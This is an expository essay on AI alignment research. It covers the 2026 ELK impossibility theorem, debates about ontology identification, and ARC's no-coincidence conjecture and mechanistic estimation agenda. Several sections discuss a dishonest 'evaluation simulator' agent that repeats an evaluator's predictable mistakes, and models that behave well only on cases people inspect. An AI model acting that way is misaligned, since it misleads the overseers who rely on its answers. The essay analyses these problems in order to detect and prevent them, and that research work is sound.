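*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this ambiguity as a theorem about a world with much more structure. It describes the AI's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Chance variables stand for facts about the world, decision variables for the AI's choices, and utility variables for the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the AI knows that variable's value when it decides.

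In the main example, an AI reads a weather report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, receives a question Q, and chooses an answer D. Sunshine, Y, influences these measurements but isn't in the report. A variable is observable at a decision if the diagram has an arrow directly from it to that decision, and latent otherwise. Sunshine is therefore latent for the AI, although the AI can guess at it from the temperature. It is also latent for the developers. They can't check an answer about sunshine against the sunshine itself, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the score U.

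The same variable can be latent for one observer and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In a diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune's position to Galle's decision. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the people asking the questions. The AI may have information they lack, or it may understand shared information better, as when a drone and its operator receive the same laser scans but only the drone can interpret them.

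A distributional shift is a change in how some of the variables behave, for example when the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from shifts to policies, so the definition covers what the agent would do under every possible shift. A robustly capable agent has the best possible policy under each shift. Solving ELK means finding a training strategy that produces an agent that can answer questions about the variables, is robustly capable at its original task, and is honest.

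ARC's own conditions only require a model to do about as well as the unaligned benchmark. Taken literally, the new condition on capability would exclude a direct translator attached to almost any real predictor, because trained networks don't respond perfectly to every shift. This makes the definition too strict, but it doesn't affect the main theorem, whose proof only requires agents that are optimal on the training distributions.

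### Honesty and truth

An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. If M^A is the agent's own causal model and o is what it observes, the answer y is honest when, for every other value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o), with both probabilities taken from M^A.

A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues note that an agent can always be honest, even if it knows little, because it only has to report its best guess. Their condition therefore doesn't demand omniscience, as requiring the truest possible answer would.

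The intended solution can still fail this definition. Suppose the SmartVault's AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal, a 30% chance that it is in a robber's pack and a 30% chance that it is in the sewer. If someone asks where the diamond is, the honest answer under this definition is "on the pedestal", even though the AI thinks the diamond is probably gone. The owner would rather hear "probably not in the vault", which the definition doesn't allow. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that such a question can have several meanings, including a request for probabilities, and that the definition would then have to change. This is a problem with the wording, so it gives no reason to think ELK is impossible.

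The definition makes belief exact, which ARC's problem statement could not do, but in a real network somebody would still have to work out what M^A is. Friedl and colleagues rely on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's proof that an agent that performs almost perfectly under enough different shifts must have learned an almost correct causal model. The theorem applies to nearly all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's decision affects only its score.

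So if the agent's observations determine the value of Y, a capable enough agent will always guess it correctly, and its honest answers will be exactly the truthful ones. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, but they can only reward answers they believe to be true.

### The steps of the proof

One of the paper's theorems covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an agent gets a point whenever its answer matches hers. The agent is 90% sure one piece has a bug, but 80% sure she will call it correct. Answering "faulty" earns 0.2 points on average and answering "correct" earns 0.8, so the best policy is to copy her mistake. Every robustly capable agent is therefore dishonest. If her mistakes were rare and followed no pattern, the honest answer would score better.

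The check is meant to find conflicts like this one. If "capable" includes scoring well on the answers themselves, capability and honesty are incompatible whenever the evaluator makes predictable mistakes. ARC's statement avoids the conflict by measuring the loss only when nobody asks a question.

The main theorem assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It uses the idea of goal misgeneralisation, which is when an agent does as well as possible in training and then, in new circumstances, competently pursues a different goal and does very badly at the original one. The proof goes as follows:

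1. Compare two goals, saying what is most probably true and saying what the engineer will say. She is always right in training, so the same policies are optimal for both.
2. Pick a situation outside training where she would be wrong, such as code that someone has written to hide a subtle fault. The two goals now call for different answers.
3. Imagine an agent that understands the world correctly and aims to match the engineer everywhere. By step 1, it also does as well as possible at telling the truth throughout training.
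4. Assume that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that it may produce any of them for all the developers know. It may then produce the agent from step 3.
5. When this agent sees the hidden fault, it answers "correct" and believes otherwise, so it is dishonest.

Friedl and colleagues call the agent in step 3 an evaluation simulator. It is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator doesn't have to be human. Calling this goal misgeneralisation is slightly odd, because training rewarded agreement with the engineer and this agent still agrees with her, while the honest agent stops earning the training reward. But the conclusion about honesty still holds, because it requires only one answer that contradicts the agent's beliefs.

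Several of the assumptions make the builder's task easier, which makes an impossibility result stronger. The feedback in training is perfect, computation is unlimited, and the agent and the developers use the same variables, so the mismatch between human and AI concepts that ARC worried about never arises. Indifference is the assumption that makes the task harder, and most of the argument depends on it.

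### What the theorem leaves open

According to the abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The formal theorem instead assumes that the training algorithm is indifferent between agents that behave identically in training, which doesn't follow from the feedback depending only on behaviour. Two such agents get the same feedback, but the algorithm may still favour one of them, perhaps because it is simpler or easier for gradient descent to reach. The paper's definitions allow an algorithm that breaks every tie in favour of the honest agent. Nobody knows how to write such an algorithm, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

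The builder lost the first round of ARC's game because of the same tie. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a regulariser, an extra term in training that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator even when the two behave the same way. The theorem doesn't replace ARC's counterexamples to the regularisers that contest entrants proposed, because with a regulariser that worked, the strategy would no longer be indifferent between the two.

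It also leaves out methods that look inside the model. ARC's reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations, whereas an agent in the 2026 paper is only a map from circumstances to policies. Two networks with the same policies count as the same agent, even if their internal workings differ. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods, which study those workings, to provide feedback.

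Christiano and colleagues gave a reason to think that looking inside a model might help. Suppose aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code and a program that turns it into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules for themselves. With the code, they might need only a few years to see which parts correspond to everyday objects, and the right match could be obvious once they found it. The researchers weren't satisfied with this, because they wanted to say how people would recognise the right match for any model.

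There is some evidence that networks contain the relevant information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a study by Burns and colleagues that found, without using labels, directions in a model's internal activity that track truth. But *Two challenges for ELK* points out that a model's beliefs are difficult to distinguish from its other representations. A model that predicts human answers presumably also represents what people believe, which in easy cases looks just like the truth.

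The phrase "with certainty" leaves a second gap, because the theorem shows that training may produce the simulator but gives no minimum probability. A strategy that produced an honest agent 999,999 times in a million would be consistent with the theorem, and so would a strategy that never produced one. Estimating the probability requires knowing how training chooses between tied agents.

For instance, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and then, in deployment, asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. The model might learn what is true, or what a slightly better version of its best evaluator would accept. If nothing in training distinguishes the two, the developers can't be certain which one the model learned, but the method could still work nearly every time.

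*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit on testing a finished model. Under its definition, tests can verify a hypothesis about a model's alignment only if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results. A different set of tests may distinguish hypotheses that the first set can't.

### A guarantee that grows

Another response to ELK tried to show that a whole class of solutions, called automated ontology identification, is impossible. These solutions use an algorithm to match an AI's concepts to human ones. The algorithm starts from a limited set of easy cases that people can label perfectly, and it has to produce a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". The reporter must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

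Both guarantees seem modest, and dropping either one makes the problem trivial. An algorithm that doesn't have to generalise can memorise its labels and answer "no" to everything else, and one that doesn't have to be safe can answer at random.

Suppose such an algorithm exists. It answers "yes" in a new case, and by the first guarantee it must be right. So we can add that case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the algorithm again. The combined set of "yes" answers never contains a mistake, because none of the reporters makes one. If we can always find another predictor that computes something useful, we can repeat this until we have covered every case, so a guarantee about one extra case implies a guarantee about all of them.

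According to the response, this is implausible because people's values affect how they extend their concepts to strange situations. Suppose surgery turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but it will starve because it can't live on any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. To treat the change as relevant to "Is the dog healthy?" but not to "Is the diamond in the vault?", the algorithm would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions. By the response's own account, this argument was not yet a formal proof.

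Commenters found several weak points. One commenter noted that an algorithm can improve forever without covering every case. Suppose the task is to recognise essays about astrology, and the algorithm only learns to ignore blank spaces at the end. It can then handle essays with one extra space, then two, then three, but it never learns anything more about astrology. One of the response's authors agreed, and suggested that the guarantee might have to cover a certain percentage of the remaining cases.

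Another commenter objected to the word "never". A vault with 20 on/off controls has about a million possible settings. If half of them are safe and the algorithm adds one at a time, it needs about half a million steps. With one error in every 1,024 steps, it has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

Other commenters thought the surprising conclusion came from assuming that a useful predictor is always available. That assumption becomes harder to believe as the range of cases grows, especially if it includes cases like the dog, where the question is unclear. ELK excludes unclear questions, so a reporter could answer "ambiguous" and the AI could choose a plan for which the answer is plainly "yes". The response argued that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of human values. That may be true near the boundary, but as one commenter pointed out, there seem to be many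 cases that people can't label even though it is clear what a correct answer would mean.

Several people also objected that repeating the process can't create information that wasn't in the original labels. The author replied that this was why the conclusion looked absurd, but that nobody had shown how much information the labels contain. So the argument shows that the two guarantees are in tension, but not that ELK is impossible. Giving up either "never" or the endless supply of useful predictors would resolve the tension, and ELK's conditions require neither.

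### Reading an impossibility result

One commenter suggested a simpler argument against automated ontology identification. Two worlds can have the same labels for every easy case but different right answers for some hard case, so no algorithm can be sure which answer is correct. The author objected that this argument would also prove ordinary machine learning impossible, because pictures labelled "cat" and "dog" always fit some other distinction too, yet classifiers usually learn the intended one.

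The theorem by Friedl and colleagues has a similar structure, with two goals instead of two worlds, so the same objection applies. A cat classifier trained on perfect labels might have learned to predict what its labellers would say rather than to recognize cats. An impossibility argument that also rules out something that works, such as this classifier, probably requires more certainty than people need.

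*How are you dealing with ontology identification* criticizes impossibility results in general because many problems that are intractable in the worst case are easy on average. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do for every possible program, yet people check particular programs all the time. Similarly, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that any general procedure for certifying alignment has limits, but accepts that not every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

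A reply to the first of these conceded that training might find the right translation by default, but called it scary to rely on this without better arguments. Ordinary machine learning has a long record of generalising well, but according to the reply, ontology identification has no comparable record. People can also check a cat classifier on new photographs, but they can't check the answers that matter most in ELK.

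It helps to relax the conditions one at a time, asking each time whether the proof still works and whether a solution would still relieve the concern. For the main theorem, the results are:

| Change to the statement | Does the proof still work? | Would a solution still help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a small, known chance of a dishonest agent | No, because it gives no minimum probability | Yes, if the chance is small enough |
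| Let training use the model's internals | Only if the strategy is still indifferent | Yes |
| Accept agents that are slightly less than optimal in training | Yes, because the simulator still qualifies | Yes, if they are still useful |
| Ask only questions that the evaluator always judges correctly | No, because the two goals never separate | Hardly, because people could already answer them |

If a change blocks the proof and a solution would still help, as in the first two rows, the original statement was too strict. If every change that blocked the proof were like the last row, the concern itself would probably be impossible to meet. An ELK co-author wrote in a discussion that if someone found an impossible case, they would want to refine the problem statement openly rather than quietly limit it to the solvable cases. They also warned that impossibility arguments about ELK often depend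 on cases where it isn't clear that the model knows the answer. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem by specifying what the agent believes.

The first two rows only show where a solution might be found, because blocking a proof doesn't supply one. Better evidence would come from experiments in which the researchers know the truth but the evaluator doesn't. The researchers could count how often training produces an honest agent and test whether using the agent's internals makes that more likely. Friedl and colleagues call for work along these lines, including tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge. A high success rate would be evidence against the view that the theorem settles the concern. Repeated failure with many different methods would make that view more plausible, but wouldn't prove it.

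## Repairing a statement after a counterexample

When a breaker finds a counterexample to a problem statement, someone has to decide what to change. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this decision in *Proofs and Refutations*, a classroom argument about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But Lakatos's students find exceptions. A cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

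Lakatos was writing about theorems, but every problem statement relies on a similar claim that anything satisfying its conditions would relieve the concern behind it. A degenerate solution is a counterexample to that claim, so the students' responses to counterexamples apply to problem statements too.

### Four ways to respond

One student insists that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron but two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It is reasonable to exclude a case if the reason would have made sense before anyone thought of the case, but not if the only thing wrong with the case is that it refutes the statement. For example, the ELK report ignores the "banana" reporter because it is needlessly complex, and that reason also applies to any other reporter with an arbitrary switch.

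Another response is to restrict the claim to cases where it seems safe, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for those, but it also holds for many dented solids that the restriction excludes. The restriction also leaves unexplained why the formula fails for the picture frame. A restricted problem statement is still useful if it covers the cases people were worried about. For example, ELK's restriction to unambiguous questions depends on the argument that people can safely leave the other questions for later.

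The students do better when they look at the proof. The proof works by removing one face, stretching the remaining surface flat as if it were rubber, cutting it into triangles and removing those one by one. This assumes that the surface will lie flat once a face is gone, but the picture frame's surface won't. Adding the hidden assumption as a condition excludes the frame and every other solid with a hole through it, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but keeps the dented solids. A problem statement can be repaired the same way, by writing out the argument that a solution would relieve the concern and finding the step that fails for the degenerate solution. Someone must then show that the new condition holds in practice, because stating it doesn't make it true. For instance, the off-switch game works if the robot's model of people is correct, which would still have to be shown for any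 actual robot.

Finally, people can replace the concept. Mathematicians came to treat V − E + F as a measurement of a surface's shape. For a closed surface in one piece with g holes through it, the value is 2 − 2g, which gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each with a value of 2. The old counterexamples are now ordinary cases. Replacing the concept is worth trying when several counterexamples seem to have the same cause, but it takes a lot of work because people have to test the new statement from the beginning.

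### Patches that fit only the known cases

The flatmates who banned dirty dishes from the sink could respond to the plates in the bath by banning them there too. Then someone leaves plates in the oven, and later on the balcony. After three amendments, the rule covers all four places where dishes have been left, but the next person puts plates under a bed. Statisticians call it overfitting when a rule fits the examples used to make it but fails on new ones.

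An amendment that forbids one hiding place for dirty plates rules out only some of the degenerate solutions. If there are infinitely many hiding places, no finite number of such amendments will rule them all out. The requirement "Every plate is clean by ten" rules out hiding dirty plates anywhere, and it still lets people scrub plates by hand.

A patch may be overfitted if a small change to the old counterexample gets around it, or if nobody can explain it without mentioning the case that prompted it. Patches can also create new counterexamples. For example, the correction term in utility indifference gave an agent no reason to build obedient machinery. So it helps to test a repaired statement on cases that played no part in the repair, ideally ones from people who haven't seen the repair.

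### Heuristic estimators

ARC has changed its formal statements several times since the ELK report, and its researchers have explained many of the changes. After ELK, they turned to finding the reasons behind a model's output, which a program can't do until someone defines "reason".

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to make progress on this in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They modeled their approach on how mathematicians argue for things they can't prove. For example, a number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If we presume that N and N + 2 are independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)², and adding this up over all N suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. The same presumption would predict infinitely many pairs of primes N and N + 1. But one number in each of those pairs is even, and pointing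 this out corrects the estimate.

A heuristic estimator would do this systematically. It takes a quantity and a list of arguments, and it presumes independence except where an argument shows a connection. For example, a circuit might output 1 only when two conditions hold: x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each condition holds for a quarter of inputs, so presuming independence gives 1/16 for both together. Adding the argument that the conditions share x₂ raises the estimate to the correct value, 1/8.

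Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, described the aim as a formal account of heuristic reasoning that might give a mathematical definition of "mechanistic anomalies", meaning outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that if we have a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check explanations, finding them becomes a search problem with a clear objective.

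This replaced the concept. ARC no longer needed to define what a model knows or to translate it into human terms, because a program could use the explanation even if no person understood it. But ARC gave up the direct answers to people's questions that ELK was meant to provide. It also had no standard for when an estimator was good enough, as it later acknowledged, so a breaker had little to attack.

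### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of 10%, he would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds a similar belief about neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random one, so something in its structure ought to explain why. Some researchers shared this intuition and others didn't, and ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to make it precise enough to debate.

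ARC had first tried the idea on triangles in random graphs, as one of its researchers explained in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Each graph had three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups was joined with a probability of about 1/√n. With 10,000 points in each group, such a graph will have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. The resulting principle turned out to be true, but for a reason that ARC found uninteresting, because the setting wasn't rich enough. ARC then moved on to circuits made of simple logic gates, which can express many mathematical claims.

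In the first circuit version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. ARC conjectured that a fast checking program, the verifier, could accept every such circuit when given a suitable short advice string, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. This had two problems. The verifier could meet these conditions without using the advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. Also, under some natural ways of generating random circuits, most circuits give the same output on every input, so there is no coincidence to explain.

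ARC chose a different coincidence, a circuit that turns 2n bits into n bits and never outputs all zeros. Another circuit might output all zeros so rarely that a few samples would miss it, so sampling no longer separates the two kinds of circuit. ARC could have banned verifiers from running the circuit on samples instead, but a breaker might then have found a verifier that did something very similar. To deal with the second problem, ARC switched to reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits behave like random shufflings of all possible inputs.

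In the current version, a reversible circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V that reads C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size), and satisfies two conditions:

1. For every C that has property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
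2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The case n = 5 shows why P would be a coincidence. There are 2^10 = 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling, each has a 1/32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros, so we expect about 32 of them to do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−32), or about 10^(−14). In general, we expect 2^n inputs ending in n zeros to give outputs that also end in n zeros, and the chance that none does is about e^(−2^n).

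At n = 5, some circuits would have property P by luck, because there are far more than 10^14 circuits. But as n increases, the number of circuits grows much more slowly than the odds against each one. The Alignment Research Center suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. At n = 20, there are fewer than e^(170,000) of these, and each has about an e^(−1,000,000) chance of having P, so we shouldn't expect any to have it by luck. ARC's Jacob Hilton explained in the comments that the property has to be this unlikely. If ten bits can specify a possibility with a 1% chance of coming true, then about ten of the 1,024 possibilities will come true by luck, and these need no explanation.

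### Verifiers that satisfy only the letter

A verifier that accepts everything meets the first condition but fails the second, which allows it to accept at most 1% of random circuits. A verifier that rejects everything meets the second condition but fails the first, because some circuits have property P. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has it, because it turns final zeros into final ones. A verifier could instead try all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, but this would take exponential time.

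A verifier that rejects everything fails the first condition only if some circuit has property P. One commenter noticed that a circuit made entirely of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always leaves an all-zeros input unchanged. If the conjecture covered only these circuits, none would have property P, and rejecting everything would be a valid solution. ARC's suggested circuits avoid this problem because their gates can be any of the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

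ARC suggested another candidate, in which V would count how often each type of gate appears and accept any circuit whose proportions look unusual. V wouldn't accept every circuit with property P this way, but the example shows that V can accept a circuit for a reason unrelated to zeros.

A breaker can go further by having V run π as a program for a limited time and accept if it prints C and is at least ten bits shorter than the standard description of C. The second condition holds because there are so few short programs that fewer than 1 in 500 random circuits can have one. The first also holds if every circuit with property P has such a program. Each of these circuits should have a shorter description, namely its position in a list of the rare circuits with the property, but working out the circuit from its position might take exponentially long. If a short, fast program always existed,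 the conjecture would be true, but V would show only that a circuit is special in some way, since it would also accept a circuit whose gates encoded English text.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) partly anticipates this. It notes that the advice might not point to any structure in the circuit, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. It would also revise the statement if a clever use of sampling made it trivial. But ARC's current best guess is that certain kinds of compression are the right way to describe structure, so it might not consider the compression verifier entirely degenerate.

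V can't avoid accepting some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. We therefore expect one such case on average, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. No other structure distinguishes the circuits that have the property from those that don't, so V has to accept all circuits of this kind.

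This tolerance is also why ARC settled for 99%. If no random circuit could be wrongly accepted, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false. (ARC's proof sketch contains a small misstatement. The circuit it constructs has property P exactly when another circuit is unsatisfiable, but ARC wrote "satisfiable".) The exact figure may not matter much, because *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, an outside follow-up, shows that under a plausible extra assumption a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

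Some people outside ARC doubt the intuition itself. One commenter argued that most true statements in mathematics are arbitrary, with no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true", and that Gödel's results make some exceptions inevitable in any system of argument. ARC's researchers replied that a reason needn't be a proof, and that they expect reasons only for coincidences too unlikely to happen by chance. They have some evidence from small circuits with property P. Neyman reported that when ARC generated such circuits at random, their structure made the reason for P immediately obvious. The personal notes *refuting NCP* take a middle position, that the principle should hold for many compressible systems "for dumb reasons" but not in general.

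The conjecture would be hard to settle with a proof. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A commenter argued that nobody could prove that a specific counterexample works either, because a proof that a family of circuits has property P could serve as the advice for each circuit in the family. Neyman answered that someone might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which one.

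Another commenter wanted ARC to show that the conjecture implies something about neural networks, and sketched a version for transformers in which the coincidence is a low average loss on text from some random process. This version is closer to the concern, but it seems to bring back the sampling problem. The advice could list a batch of texts on which the transformer does well, and V could check its loss on them. Such a batch exists for every transformer with a low average loss, but not for an untrained one whose predictions are nearly uniform. V would then satisfy both conditions while treating the transformer as a black box.

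### The matching sampling principle

During 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work around a more practical question. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a plan to train a model against a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. The training needs an estimate of how often the detector would fire, and random sampling is far too slow for rare catastrophes. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold, each has a one in a million chance, and someone who understands the model can tell that they are independent. The probability that the detector fires is then 10^(−18). Sampling the combination directly would take about 10^18 runs, whereas sampling the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

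The matching sampling principle concerns estimates of a network's average output. In ARC's first attempt, every architecture has an estimator G, which reads the network's weights θ, an explanation π no longer than roughly the size of θ, and a tolerance ε. G must meet three conditions:

1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling 1/ε² inputs achieves on average.
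3. It is mechanistic.

ARC found a degenerate solution to this itself. The explanation can simply contain the answer, and G can copy it out.

A narrow patch would forbid π from containing the answer, and π could then contain twice the answer. ARC instead identified the assumption behind its use of "explanation", which is that anyone who understands a network can answer many questions about it. It gave the network a second input c, the context, and required G to be accurate on average over random contexts. The explanation has to be the same for all of them. If c has 100 bits, π has no room for 2^100 answers. (If c has only ten bits, the explanation of a large network could still list all 1,024 answers, so the repair only works when there are too many contexts to list.)

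This principle is less formal than the no-coincidence conjecture, because nobody has defined "mechanistic", but it is closer to being usable. It also gives ARC a standard for judging its methods, which it had lacked for heuristic estimators. However, G may trust π without checking it, whereas V had to check its advice. ARC accepts this because its eventual guarantee would be an average over the randomness of training. A further variant requires an algorithm to find the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes. ARC considers this doubling of the computation a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

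The second condition is weakest for the rare events that prompted the work. Suppose a catastrophe happens on one input in a billion and ε² is one in a million. Sampling a million inputs gives an expected squared error of about 10^(−15). An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of 10^(−18), a thousand times smaller. The explainer *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point with a lock that opens on only one combination. Always returning zero fails once ε² is well below one in a billion, but G then has time for more than a billion runs, and ordinary sampling would find the problem too.

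An estimator could match sampling everywhere and still be unable to distinguish a model that never causes a catastrophe from one that very rarely does. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure. Most of the value for safety depends on this expectation, which isn't part of the principle. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano has since described a bolder conjecture that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does.

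### What "mechanistic" has to exclude

Without the third condition, plain sampling would qualify, since the first two describe exactly what it achieves. In the Alignment Research Center's informal explanation, a mechanistic estimator derives the average from the network's structure, while someone who samples can infer that there must be some reason for the average but doesn't learn what it is.

Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. G runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says G should return 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because it has checked only 100 inputs and has no structural argument that the other million or so are similar. If the network really does output 1 everywhere, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and G may return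 1 once it has that explanation.

ARC's rule of thumb in 2025 was that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, though ARC warned that this wasn't entirely correct. The rule is too strict and also too weak. It is too weak because a method that checks the first 100 inputs in numerical order and assumes the rest look the same uses no randomness but has the same fault as sampling.

A 2026 account by an ARC researcher gives an example that the rule wrongly excludes. Each number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and their scores total 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic method assumes that the unchecked scores average zero and returns 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. It can pick its numbers at random because it doesn't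 use their scores to estimate the unchecked ones.

The 2026 account uses a better rule, which forbids assuming that any object's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. Objects include single neurons and anything complicated derived from the network, so a breaker can't get around the rule by building a new object out of the network and sampling that. The rule comes from the concern itself, because a deceptive model behaves well on the cases people look at, and extrapolating from those cases would make it seem trustworthy.

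A program can't check what an estimator assumes. A breaker could write an explanation that names a set of inputs and asserts that the network behaves typically on them. Some set will always be accurate enough, because random sets of the same size are accurate enough on average. The estimator G doesn't have to verify its explanation, so it would be following the explanation even though its estimate was a sample average. ARC would presumably answer that the explanation describes no structure. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what counts as an explanation, much like the judgements about what a model "knows" in ELK.

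ARC has also had to make an exception for data. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask it for homework help, so an estimator has to learn that from samples. The 2026 account justifies the exception on the grounds that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the world that way, except where someone has poisoned the data. Its author admits that the term "mechanistic" is even more confusing in this case.

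### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

The exception for data was already David Matolcsi's main worry. He worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and then published three critical posts about its plans. ARC supported him in writing them, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends them.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi doubted the no-coincidence principle even within mathematics. His example is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that nobody has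 found. He called this awkward for a foundation of an alignment agenda. The case doesn't refute the principle, but no case of this kind could if ARC can always answer that the explanation will be found later.

Matolcsi's larger objection concerned what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote it that way, and the network contains no deeper explanation. An explanation therefore has to accept some facts as given. But if it may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, it is useless for detecting deception, and he saw no way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

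He also worried about how the search for explanations would use its computing budget. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity connects them. If the search got credit for finding the connection, it might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that could contain deception.

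One ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone the question of empirical regularities, then conceded that no realistic application could avoid it. In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, gave a fuller reply. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had expected to accept some logical facts as unexplained regularities, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It had since decided that it must explain everything in a purely computational system, and that only facts about outside data may go unexplained. For example, if a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive that figure from the program more accurately than by playing out games.

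This change makes the claim easier to refute. Under the earlier view, ARC could have dismissed any behaviour it failed to explain as an empirical regularity, which is a form of monster-barring. The reply rules this out for purely computational systems and describes the new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable".

The reply about the search for explanations was that ARC no longer has to choose which facts deserve effort. It now wants a single explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network, that helps answer random questions about it. The explanation leaves out details with no structure behind them, and the estimator handles those by computing for longer.

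The line between data and model still depends on a preference for simple facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact about the data. The claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favors simple facts shouldn't accept it as given. The argument is plausible, but ARC hasn't tested it and plans to do so only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

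The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results so far don't test the disputed part. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling for simple, wide networks with random weights. The problems in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* have no learned parameters either, so they need no explanation π. In the 2026 account, an ARC researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves finding and using structure, and that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag".

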